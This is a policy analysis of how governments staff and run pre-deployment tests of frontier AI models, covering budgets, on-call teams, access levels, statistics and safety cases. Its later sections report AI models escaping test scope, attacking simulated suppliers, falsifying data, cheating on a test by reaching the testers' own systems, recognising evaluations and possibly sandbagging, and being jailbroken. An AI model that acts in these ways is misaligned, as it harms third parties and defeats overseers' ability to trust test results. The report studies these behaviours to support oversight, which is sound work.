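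Outsiders can supply tests as well as testers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of test questions that the company Scale AI produced to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. The government might have taken much longer to write such a test itself. But Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so the government needs its own chemists to check that the questions are fair and difficult enough.

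### Staff, budgets and pay

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute reported a budget of £66 million per financial year, less than the £80 million that the head of MI6 has cited. It has at least 100 technical staff, priority access to public computing programs worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards. This would add £40 million a year if spread over three years, or almost triple the budget if spent in one.

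The same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The lab could become a good source of biologists for model tests. But OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits to use their models, so a regulator that borrowed the lab's staff would have to check whether their work depended on a company whose models they were about to test.

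CAISI, the American testing center, which the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, is much smaller than AISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

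The center has also lost staff, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials now report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. Some people hope closer ties to the president will bring the center more money. But losing three senior people would be a large loss for such a small team, and critics fear that the White House could soften its findings.

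Congress has considered giving CAISI ten times as much. The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Obernolte had said the center probably needed close to that amount. In July he proposed an amendment with the same figure to a bill in committee, then withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know what the center would need. FedScoop adds that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the amendment.

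At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, $100 million is about £75 million, so the increase would bring CAISI's funding roughly level with AISI's before the new British money. But CAISI would have more to do, since under the June draft it would also write voluntary standards, monitor foreign competitors, license verification organizations and help maintainers of open-source software find flaws.

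The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. The Office has to enforce a law as well as test models, so comparing its total staff with AISI's would exaggerate its testing capacity. The Commission initially funded the Office with €46.5 million moved from existing programs.

All three institutions pay far less than the companies they test. In 2025, AISI advertised research engineer jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. At the top of that range, about £69,000 was ordinary civil service pay and the rest was a special allowance for technical skills. Anthropic was then offering research engineers in San Francisco roughly $315,000 to $560,000 (£235,000 to £417,000), not counting shares. American federal scientists generally cannot earn more than about $200,000. The AI Office hires many of its specialists as contract staff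 on the EU's fixed pay scale, which started at around €4,000 a month in 2024.

### Special hiring rules and secondments

Governments can use several exceptions to their normal hiring rules. American agencies can hire for some AI jobs without the usual ranking of candidates. They can also appoint a "special government employee", who keeps an outside job and works for the government for up to 130 days in any 365, enough for four 30-day tests. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, they can borrow people from universities and some nonprofits, but not from ordinary companies. These assignments last two years and can usually be renewed for another two. British departments can take people on secondment or appoint them for up to two years without an open competition.

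NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers. Short appointments bring in recent knowledge, but a specialist who leaves after two years may have spent the first six months learning how government works.

SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a 2023 memo from an American think tank, compares ways to staff a body that reviews AI tools. Permanent employees would build knowledge inside the government and have fewer conflicts of interest, but they would cost more, and fewer people would move between government and industry. Rotating fellows from companies and universities would cost less and know the latest methods, but developers might be reluctant to submit a tool if a competitor's employee could see how it worked. Part-time contractors would be cheaper still, though there might not be enough of them.

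The fourth option combines a small permanent staff with a federally funded research and development center, a nonprofit institution that works for the government under a long-term contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department because no existing federal institution has enough flexibility, scale and technical depth. Such a laboratory can usually pay more than the civil service and keep its experts longer. SCSP warns that it may not save money overall and could also struggle to recruit. The laboratory would be a good place to employ the people who build tests, as long as the regulator keeps enough experts to challenge the laboratory's conclusions.

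### What makes a team "on call"

An on-call team is a group of named experts whom the regulator has cleared and contracted in advance, and who must start work within a set time of being called. They may be the regulator's own employees on a duty rota or outsiders with other jobs. The table compares on-call teams with three similar arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does the regulator know who will come? | Must they start within a set time? | Are they on site between cases? |
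|---|---|---|---|
| On-call team | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advisory panel | Yes | No | No |
| Consultancy contract | Not usually, since the firm chooses | Only if the contract requires it | No |
| Permanent inspector | Yes | They are already at work | Yes |

Members of an advisory panel give opinions and can miss a meeting when they are busy. A regulator can also buy expertise from a consultancy. In 2025, the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating general-purpose models. Such a contract can create an on-call team if it names the people and sets a response time. Otherwise, the firm's best biologist may be working for another client when the regulator faces an emergency.

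The regulator has to settle the following before it needs the team:

- Security clearance: vetting for the most sensitive material can take many months.
- Contracts: these should set the daily fee, protect the experts from lawsuits over honest mistakes, and commit their regular employers to releasing them.
- Conflict checks: experts should declare their interests when they join and again at each call, in case they have since bought shares or accepted a job offer.
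- Secure computing: the team needs computers that can run a frontier model without an internet connection, or a guaranteed place to work at the developer's site.
- Tools: permanent staff should keep the testing software up to date and try it on each new generation of models.
- Authority to enter: the statute must let the team into offices and computer systems, so that nobody has to negotiate access on the day.
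- A named leader: one person assigns the work, speaks to the developer and decides when the team has enough evidence.
- A response time: five working days may be enough for a planned test, but after an incident the leader should answer within an hour and the team should start within a day.

An employer's promise to release an expert for on-call work may not be enough. In 2022 Congress gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency's reservists, who leave their regular jobs to help after disasters, the same job protection as military reservists. An AI regulator's reservists would need similar protection. The regulator should also hold an unannounced exercise with an open-weight model at least once a year to find problems such as an expired password or a missing software license, which could delay the team by a day.

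### Crash investigators, nuclear scientists and the EU's panel

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, keeps a team on call. Aircraft operators must notify the board immediately after a crash. If the crash is serious enough, the board sends a "go team" of three to more than a dozen specialists. They are permanent employees who take turns on duty, during which they must be reachable 24 hours a day. An investigator-in-charge leads them, and each specialist covers one subject, such as engines, weather or human performance. Federal law lets them enter the site and examine wreckage and records.

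The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot impose them, so it is closer to an evaluator than a regulator. It also relies on manufacturers, who normally take part in investigations of their aircraft, under the board's direction, because nobody else knows the machines as well. Lawyers and insurers cannot join, but researchers at RAND warned in 2000 that manufacturers facing lawsuits still had a strong reason to influence the findings. An AI regulator could similarly have a developer's engineers explain their system to the team but not write the team's conclusions.

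A go team is a good template for responding to incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face, where investigators would need to preserve the agents' logs and the exact version of the model before anyone deleted or changed them. It is a less complete template for pre-deployment tests, where nothing has gone wrong yet and the team has to look for dangers that may not exist.

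The US Nuclear Emergency Support Team, created in 1974 after an extortionist threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston, is closer to a reserve. Many of its members are scientists and engineers who work full-time at the national laboratories and volunteer for emergency duty. The Department of Energy runs the team. The FBI can call on it when someone threatens to use a nuclear device, and state or local officials can ask the department's regional teams to deal with a radioactive leak. Members train with the police and the military, and their equipment stays packed. The team shows that a government can keep rare specialists ready without employing them only to wait. Unlike a university biologist, however, most of its members already have security clearance and a government-funded employer that expects them to go when called.

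The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts to advise the AI Office. The Commission selects them for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of every AI developer, declare their interests publicly and take instructions from nobody. National authorities can also ask them for help, and may have to pay for it.

The panel can start a case itself, which neither of the American teams can do. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with its facts and reasons, if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or if it thinks the Commission has failed to recognize a model as posing systemic risk. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but if it evaluates the model, it may appoint members of the panel to do the work.

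This makes the panel mainly an advisory body that can issue alerts. Its members have no general duty to stop their other work and test a model within a set time. The alerts are still valuable, because a regulator under political pressure may prefer not to examine a model, and a written alert makes that choice harder to defend later. A national regulator could give its reservists the same right to issue alerts and go further than the EU by requiring itself to publish a reply.

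### Inspectors inside nuclear plants and AI companies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at almost every nuclear power site. The plant's owner must give them free office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Residents walk around the plant, read its records and watch repairs and tests. Specialists in subjects such as fire protection visit from regional offices. A resident inspector normally has to leave a site after seven years.

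Resident inspectors can miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Congress's auditors concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognized how much they mattered. Residents therefore need to be able to call a specialist quickly when they see something odd.

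The draft SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) would give government evaluators inside AI companies a larger job than the NRC's resident inspectors have. Hashim and colleagues explain that the evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, whereas nuclear inspectors mostly check that a plant is following its license. In the statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, the bill's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, describes the plan as bringing in "an outside set of eyes".

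Evaluators inside a company would hear about a model months before the company applied to release it. They could watch how its abilities changed during training, and would notice if the company began using it internally without telling anyone. They could also advise the regulator on which experts an on-call team should include. For example, if they reported that a new model was unusually good at chemistry but no better than the last one at hacking, the regulator could send more chemists.

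Several leading companies have called for outside organizations to do similar work. In response, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors to systems, data, offices and private conversations with staff. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings with only limited and temporary redactions. They say companies should not be able to sue evaluators or cut their funding over an unflattering result.

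These conditions would also help government evaluators. A statute can guarantee access that a private organization has to negotiate, and a developer cannot cut a civil servant's pay. But the letter concerns evaluators outside government, so it says little about pressure from politicians. CAISI's evaluators would need protection from both developers and politicians, since the center has already stopped publishing under the present administration.

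Stationing evaluators inside companies also takes them away from other work. Putting three in each of six companies would require 18 people and, at $250,000 each, cost $4.5 million a year, almost half of CAISI's current budget. No evaluator could realistically master biology, cybersecurity and the company's own software. A regulator with a small staff would do better to place two resident evaluators at each large developer and give them specialist teams to call on.

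### How many teams a regulator needs

Suppose 24 models a year need a full test and each occupies one team for 30 days. These figures, like the costs below, are illustrative. The average number of tests running at once is:

λ = 24 × 30 ÷ 365 = 1.97

Two teams would seem to be enough. But models do not arrive at even intervals, so the regulator will sometimes have four or five to test at once, and sometimes none. If they arrive at random and independently, the number of tests in progress follows the Poisson distribution. The probability that exactly *k* tests are running on a given day is:

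P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Here *e* is about 2.718 and *k!* means *k* multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1. The probabilities for zero, one, two and three tests are 13.9, 27.4, 27.1 and 17.8 percent. They add up to 86.2 percent, so the regulator needs more than three teams about 14 percent of the time, or 50 days a year. The probabilities for four and five tests are 8.8 and 3.5 percent, and the regulator needs more than five teams only 1.6 percent of the time.

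But developers do not release models independently of one another. One company may hurry to answer a competitor's launch, or several may aim for the same conference. If the same 24 models always arrived in pairs, there would be 12 arrivals a year and an average of 0.99 pairs in testing. The last column shows the results of applying the formula to pairs.

| Teams needed at once | Random arrivals | Arrivals in pairs |
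|---|---|---|
| More than three | 14% of the time | 26% of the time |
| More than five | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| More than six | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The regulator runs out of its first five teams almost five times as often when models come in pairs, even though the average workload is the same in both cases, so a budget based on the average would not account for the difference.

If a team of five costs £1 million a year, a regulator that wanted six teams could employ them all for £6 million, but on average four of the six would have no model to test. Alternatively, it could employ three teams and keep three in reserve. Say each reserve team costs £100,000 a year to keep ready and £8,000 for each day it works. If models arrived at random, the reserve teams would work a total of 74 days a year, and the regulator would spend £3.9 million: £3 million on the permanent teams, £0.3 million on keeping the reserves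 ready and £0.6 million on the days they worked. If models arrived in pairs, the reserves would work 151 days and the total would be £4.5 million.

At these prices, an on-call team is cheaper than a permanent one only if it works fewer than about 112 days a year. If work arrives at random, the third team would be busy for 115 days and the fourth for 50, so it makes sense to employ three teams permanently and keep the fourth on call. If on-call experts charged twice as much, the limit would fall to 56 days, and the fourth team would still be slightly cheaper on call.

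The calculation understates the value of permanent teams, because between tests they can write new ones, inspect developers and examine models already in use. It also assumes that reservists are always available. Suppose a reserve team needs five different skills and any given expert is available 70 percent of the time. With one expert listed for each skill, the regulator can assemble a full team only 17 percent of the time. With two for each skill the figure is 62 percent, and with three it is 87 percent. Three reserve teams might therefore need a list of 45 people or more, which could raise the cost of keeping them ready.

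The results also depend on how long tests take. If overruns raised the average to 45 days, more than three teams would be needed 34 percent of the time, so a regulator with tight legal deadlines should plan for some overruns.

### Company experts, part-timers and AI testers

Most of the best engineers who train frontier models already work for AI companies because the pay is higher. But testers don't need to be able to build a model, and many good virologists, statisticians and pharmacists work elsewhere. AISI has also recruited leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which suggests that some people will accept lower pay for public work. A reserve could attract others who would never join the civil service full-time, including academics and retired employees of AI developers who no longer hold shares in them.

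The regulator will still have trouble finding people with recent experience training the largest models. This is a good reason to give testers access to a developer's records and staff, so they can learn from its engineers without the regulator having to employ them.

Part-time experts can also lack continuity. A biologist who last worked for the regulator eight months ago will not know how the tools have changed, or why the team rejected a certain type of question in the spring. This is a serious weakness if reservists run a whole test, but it matters less if permanent staff lead every team, maintain the tools and keep the records. A reserve team might have two permanent members and three outsiders, each of whom spends at least ten days a year with the regulator even when no model needs testing. The regulator would need a few more employees than calculated, but it would avoid relying on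 a team of strangers.

AI agents may soon make large teams unnecessary. AISI already publishes Inspect, software that helps researchers run evaluations, and agents can write test programs, attack a model's safeguards thousands of times overnight and sort the results. If they cut the average test from 30 days to 10, the average number of tests in progress would fall to 0.66, and the regulator would need more than three teams only 0.5 percent of the time. However, lawmakers might then require more tests, and testing 72 models for 10 days each takes as much work as testing 24 for 30 days each.

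Agents are likely to take over tasks with a clear result first, such as attacking a simulated network, because they do these best. A person still has to decide whether the simulated network resembles a real hospital's, question a developer's staff and answer for the conclusion in court. The regulator should therefore expect to employ fewer people to run tests, but no fewer to design them and judge the results.

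The agents also need checking. The most capable ones come from the companies that the regulator oversees, and an agent built on a developer's model might miss faults that it shares with the model it is testing. The regulator should use agents from at least two developers and run them on its own computers. It should also hide known faults in some of the models it gives them to test, and stop relying on any agent that repeatedly misses those faults.

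## What a pre-deployment test can show

A regulator with a skilled team and the legal right to examine a model can still learn little if the team tests the wrong thing. Testers may want to know what a model can do, whether its safeguards stop people from misusing it, how it tends to behave when nobody is misusing it, or whether a product built on it works safely in its setting. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might be unable to help anyone make a biological weapon but still delete a customer's files without asking.

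### Four questions and how to test them

Testers measure a model's ability by giving it tasks with checkable results and trying to get its best performance. They provide good tools and plenty of computing time and, if possible, use a version of the model that does not refuse requests. In a hacking test, the model might have to break into a practice network and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof.

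Testers can't ask a model to make a real biological weapon, so they use substitutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, includes a 322-question test about problems in virology experiments, on which experts averaged 22.1 percent and Astra scored 55.8 percent. But answering questions is easier than working at a laboratory bench. In a more direct test, two groups of amateurs attempt the same harmless laboratory task, and only one group can use the model, though this can take months.

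Testers check safeguards by trying to get around them. They look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, and especially "universal" ones that work on many different requests. AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that Government Accountability Office investigators had developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the safeguards.

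Determined experts can usually get past safeguards, so measuring how much time and skill they need is more useful than recording a pass or a fail. Testers should also count the harmless requests that the safeguards block. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests they should have refused, compared with 66.2 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's safeguards allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3 percent compared with 99 percent.

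To study behavior, testers give the model an ordinary-looking job, leave it an opportunity to do something wrong, and count how often it does. They must not ask for the bad behavior, because they want to know what the model would do unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research.

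A product needs its own test in the place where people will use it. A hospital that wants a tool to draft discharge letters could run it on several hundred past cases and have doctors compare each letter with the patient's records. It could then check whether doctors using the tool catch the errors that remain.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf, shows why tests should cover the whole product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the center had early access and then attacked the released version in July 2025. The testers found two software flaws that they at first thought were harmless because of the product's other protections. When they combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, they could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but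 it has not published how long the testing took or how many attempts the success rate is based on.

A test of the model alone would have missed those flaws. CAISI had access before the launch but found them when customers were already using the product, so early access does not guarantee that testers will find a fault in time.

### Why a failed attempt does not prove an ability absent

In April 2026 AISI published a test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete a year earlier. AISI also tested it on two simulated networks, called cyber ranges. Taking over one of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview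 finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The model failed the other range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control technology. The following month, the AI Security Institute tested a newer version, which completed the range in three of ten attempts. A regulator that had seen only the first result might have concluded that the model could not attack industrial systems.

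AISI had warned in April against drawing strong conclusions from the failure. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the test did little to measure its skill with industrial equipment. AISI had also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. The model's results were still improving at that limit, and an attacker with more money could run it for longer.

A model can also score badly because it refuses to answer. On 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, Astra scored 63.3 percent, below the 80 percent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. The model's real ability lies between the two figures, and testers need a version that answers the questions to measure it.

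A success is stronger evidence than a failure, but testers have to check that it is genuine. In one AI Security Institute (AISI) hacking test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI caught this, but warns that its checks may miss other attempts to cheat. A model may also succeed because the answers were in its training data.

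Even a genuine success in a test can overstate the danger a model poses. AISI's cyber ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A regulator should expect most findings about ability to be similarly limited.

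Realistic tests of hacking ability are also dangerous. AISI gave agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, because a real attacker would have similar freedom. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its testing by 1 October. These controls are necessary, but a model tested with fewer tools may do worse than it would when used by an attacker.

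### Levels of access

| Access | What testers can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the model as a customer would | Whether customers can get harmful help, but not what refusals conceal |
| Version without safeguards | Measure abilities directly | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |
| Reasoning text | Read the working that the model writes before it acts | Whether a bad action looks deliberate, and whether the model mentioned a test |
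| Training records | Check what the model learned from | Whether it had seen the questions or practiced on similar tests |
| Weights | Retrain the model and study its internal activity | How easily someone could remove its safeguards, and whether it shows signs of awareness that it did not write down |

AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 shows what deep access makes possible. From May to August, the institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal rules and the reasoning text of the models used to detect misuse. The teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a version, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again.

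AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters. By the end, AISI believed the safeguards were substantially stronger and that an attacker would probably attract attention while trying to defeat them. In its account, OpenAI does not say how many weaknesses remained when GPT-5 came out.

Anthropic gave similar access to AISI and CAISI. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the two institutes tested several versions of the company's filters before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One finding led Anthropic to restructure the filters instead of fixing a single weakness. But the company did not disclose how many flaws the testers found or how long they worked.

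Testers with this much help can find flaws that most criminals would not, so they may overstate the immediate danger. Finding the flaws first is worth that risk. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that testers can still find problems after a launch, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before release.

Limited access also makes a developer's own results hard to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results depended on private testing methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. Simula adds that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google on some points. A regulator should therefore repeat a sample of the developer's tests itself.

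Rost hypothesizes from six cases that access to an AI system will not always be enough to understand it. A court could understand COMPAS if its maker disclosed the formula, but a frontier model may recognize a test and change its behavior, and full access to its weights and training logs does not solve that problem. The argument is persuasive about behavior, but testers still need access to measure abilities and safeguards.

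### Statistical limits

Suppose testers give a model 300 independent chances to fail in a certain way and it never does. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5 percent when *p* is 0.0099, so the testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, but they cannot conclude that it is zero.

If a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 trials, that limit is 1 percent, which is far too high for a widely used product. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

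The trials must also be independent. If the testers wrote ten scenarios and worded each one 30 ways, they would have 300 trials but perhaps only ten separate chances to find a problem. In the worst case, where the wording makes no difference to the result, the upper limit rises from 1 percent to 26 percent.

Small tests also make comparisons unreliable. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the first version in three. But three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of 7 to 65 percent, and six with a rate of 26 to 88 percent, so luck could explain the difference. The AI Security Institute has published a tool that stops testing where results are precise enough and directs computing power to where they are still uncertain.

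More trials make a test's result more precise, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put Astra through the same simulated research task 10,000 times before its release. The model falsified data in 17 runs, or 0.17 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But OpenAI says Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about how well Astra would behave, because Apollo had only three days and the model so often recognized that it might be in a test.

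### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change its behavior. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it might be being tested in 41 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The tests differed, so these figures do not show which model is more aware.

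A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave as usual, so the 96 percent figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in all those cases. But testers can no longer assume that good behavior in a test predicts good behavior in real use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that is both aware of being tested and capable of deception could appear harmless during testing and act differently after release.

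The testers could look only at the runs in which the model did not mention a test. But if it mentioned one in 96 percent of 500 runs, only 20 would be left, and even with no failures in those 20, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent. Some of the 20 might also involve awareness that the model did not write down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model did not always put such awareness into words.

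Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. Before Astra's release, AISI placed it in simulations of difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went outside its task and attacked the simulated internet, including suppliers of open-source software. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more clearly, the model did so in two of 500 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.3 percent.

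Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. However, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they took unauthorized actions. AISI began further experiments to tell these explanations apart. OpenAI's summary does not give the test's length or name any change the company made because of it.

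Two tests of OpenAI's new model, Astra, seem to conflict. The AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked software suppliers in the institute's simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. In its own test, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, with simulated tool responses. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. Both results can be right, since everyday coding differs from a hard hacking challenge. A regulator that saw only one of them would get a misleading picture of Astra.

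Using real tasks also made the test harder for Astra to recognize. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the coding tasks, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios. When OpenAI gave another model a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real, the model chose wrongly 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Replaying past work is therefore promising, but it will not cover jobs that nobody has yet given to a model.

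Evaluation awareness matters less for tests of ability. A learner driver may obey the speed limit only because an examiner is in the car, but the examiner's presence cannot give the learner the skill to park. Similarly, a model that breaks into a difficult practice network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it suspected a test. However, a model that suspects a test may deliberately do badly to seem harmless, which gives testers another reason to distrust a failure.

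### Gaps in the public record

Developers and governments publish enough to show that tests can find serious problems, but rarely enough to trace a problem from its discovery to its fix. For example, AISI's April report on Mythos Preview gives detailed scores but omits how long the test lasted, how much access the testers had and what, if anything, Anthropic changed in response.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, tried to trace what happened after outside tests. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, universities and testing organizations. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly linked any specific and proportionate response to the finding. In a wider group of 211 findings, 40 had some documented effect on policy, but only one case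 involved binding action.

The study cannot show that companies ignored the other 154 findings, because a developer may fix a flaw without announcing it, to avoid helping attackers, or without crediting the tester. Outsiders cannot tell an unannounced repair from no repair. A regulator could require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing, test the remedy again, and publish at least the date and the outcome.

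The American government publishes even less about its own tests. The White House had still not published its framework for reviewing models after finalizing it in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping test questions and attack methods secret makes sense, but secrecy is much harder to justify for the general standard a model has to meet.

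### How a result becomes a decision

After a test, someone still has to compare the score with a limit, consider the uncertainty and choose between approval, conditions, more tests and refusal. Anthropic decided from its own results that Mythos Preview was too capable for general release (*System Card*, 2026). OpenAI found that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking and released it with stronger safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Anthropic added protections (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). These decisions relied on different mixtures of fixed thresholds, argument and judgment.

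A regulator can set the pass mark before a test starts, so that neither a developer nor a minister can move it after seeing the result. OpenAI uses four biology tests to decide whether Astra needs the safeguards for the company's "High" level. Astra exceeded the warning level on three, so OpenAI applied those safeguards. The company also reports that two of those three tests may have become too easy to be useful. Pass marks therefore need regular revision. A developer may also train its model to do well on the test without making it safer.

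A pass mark should specify how certain the testers must be. If the rule is "a failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence", a model can pass with 300 trials and no failures. If it fails once, it needs about 475 trials in total with no further failures. The rule must also limit repeat tests. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 300-trial test. If its developer could repeat the whole test 20 times and submit the best result, the chance of a pass would rise to 63 percent.

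Different people should set a standard and decide which models meet it. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency does both for a classified standard of hacking ability. Those decisions determine which models the government asks to examine before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch errors, and proposes assessments by federally funded research centers. These assessments would take longer, but the centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money.

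A **safety case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer might argue that its model cannot give an amateur substantial help with a weapon, or that safeguards will prevent a capable model from doing so. Each claim needs evidence, and the regulator can look for the claim with the weakest support. Unlike a list of pass marks, a safety case can cover a new type of model that has no standard test.

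Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which resembles a safety case, sets out specific ways Mythos Preview could cause harm through its own behavior. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that its staff had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Readers can see which part of the argument this weakens, which would be difficult if Anthropic had published only an overall conclusion.

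Safety cases can also become paperwork that justifies a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI regulator should have a separate team try to refute each safety case and reject arguments that rest mainly on a lack of earlier accidents.

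Experts can use their judgment to combine evidence that no formula covers, such as a slightly worrying test result and an accident at another company. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behavior "very low", but in 2026 it raised the rating to "low". The company had become less certain after incidents in hacking tests, as it discussed in its August risk report. This was a sensible response to new evidence, but an outsider cannot tell how much more evidence would raise the rating to "moderate". Experts may also defer to a confident colleague or to the company whose model they are assessing.

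The regulator should set pass marks for dangers that testers can measure well, such as help with known weapons, and require a safety case for the rest. Experts would judge the safety case and record their reasons and disagreements. A strong safety case for other dangers should not make up for missing a pass mark. For example, a model whose safeguards fail the weapons test should not be released, even if it behaves well in office work.

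### Whether testing is mature enough for approval decisions

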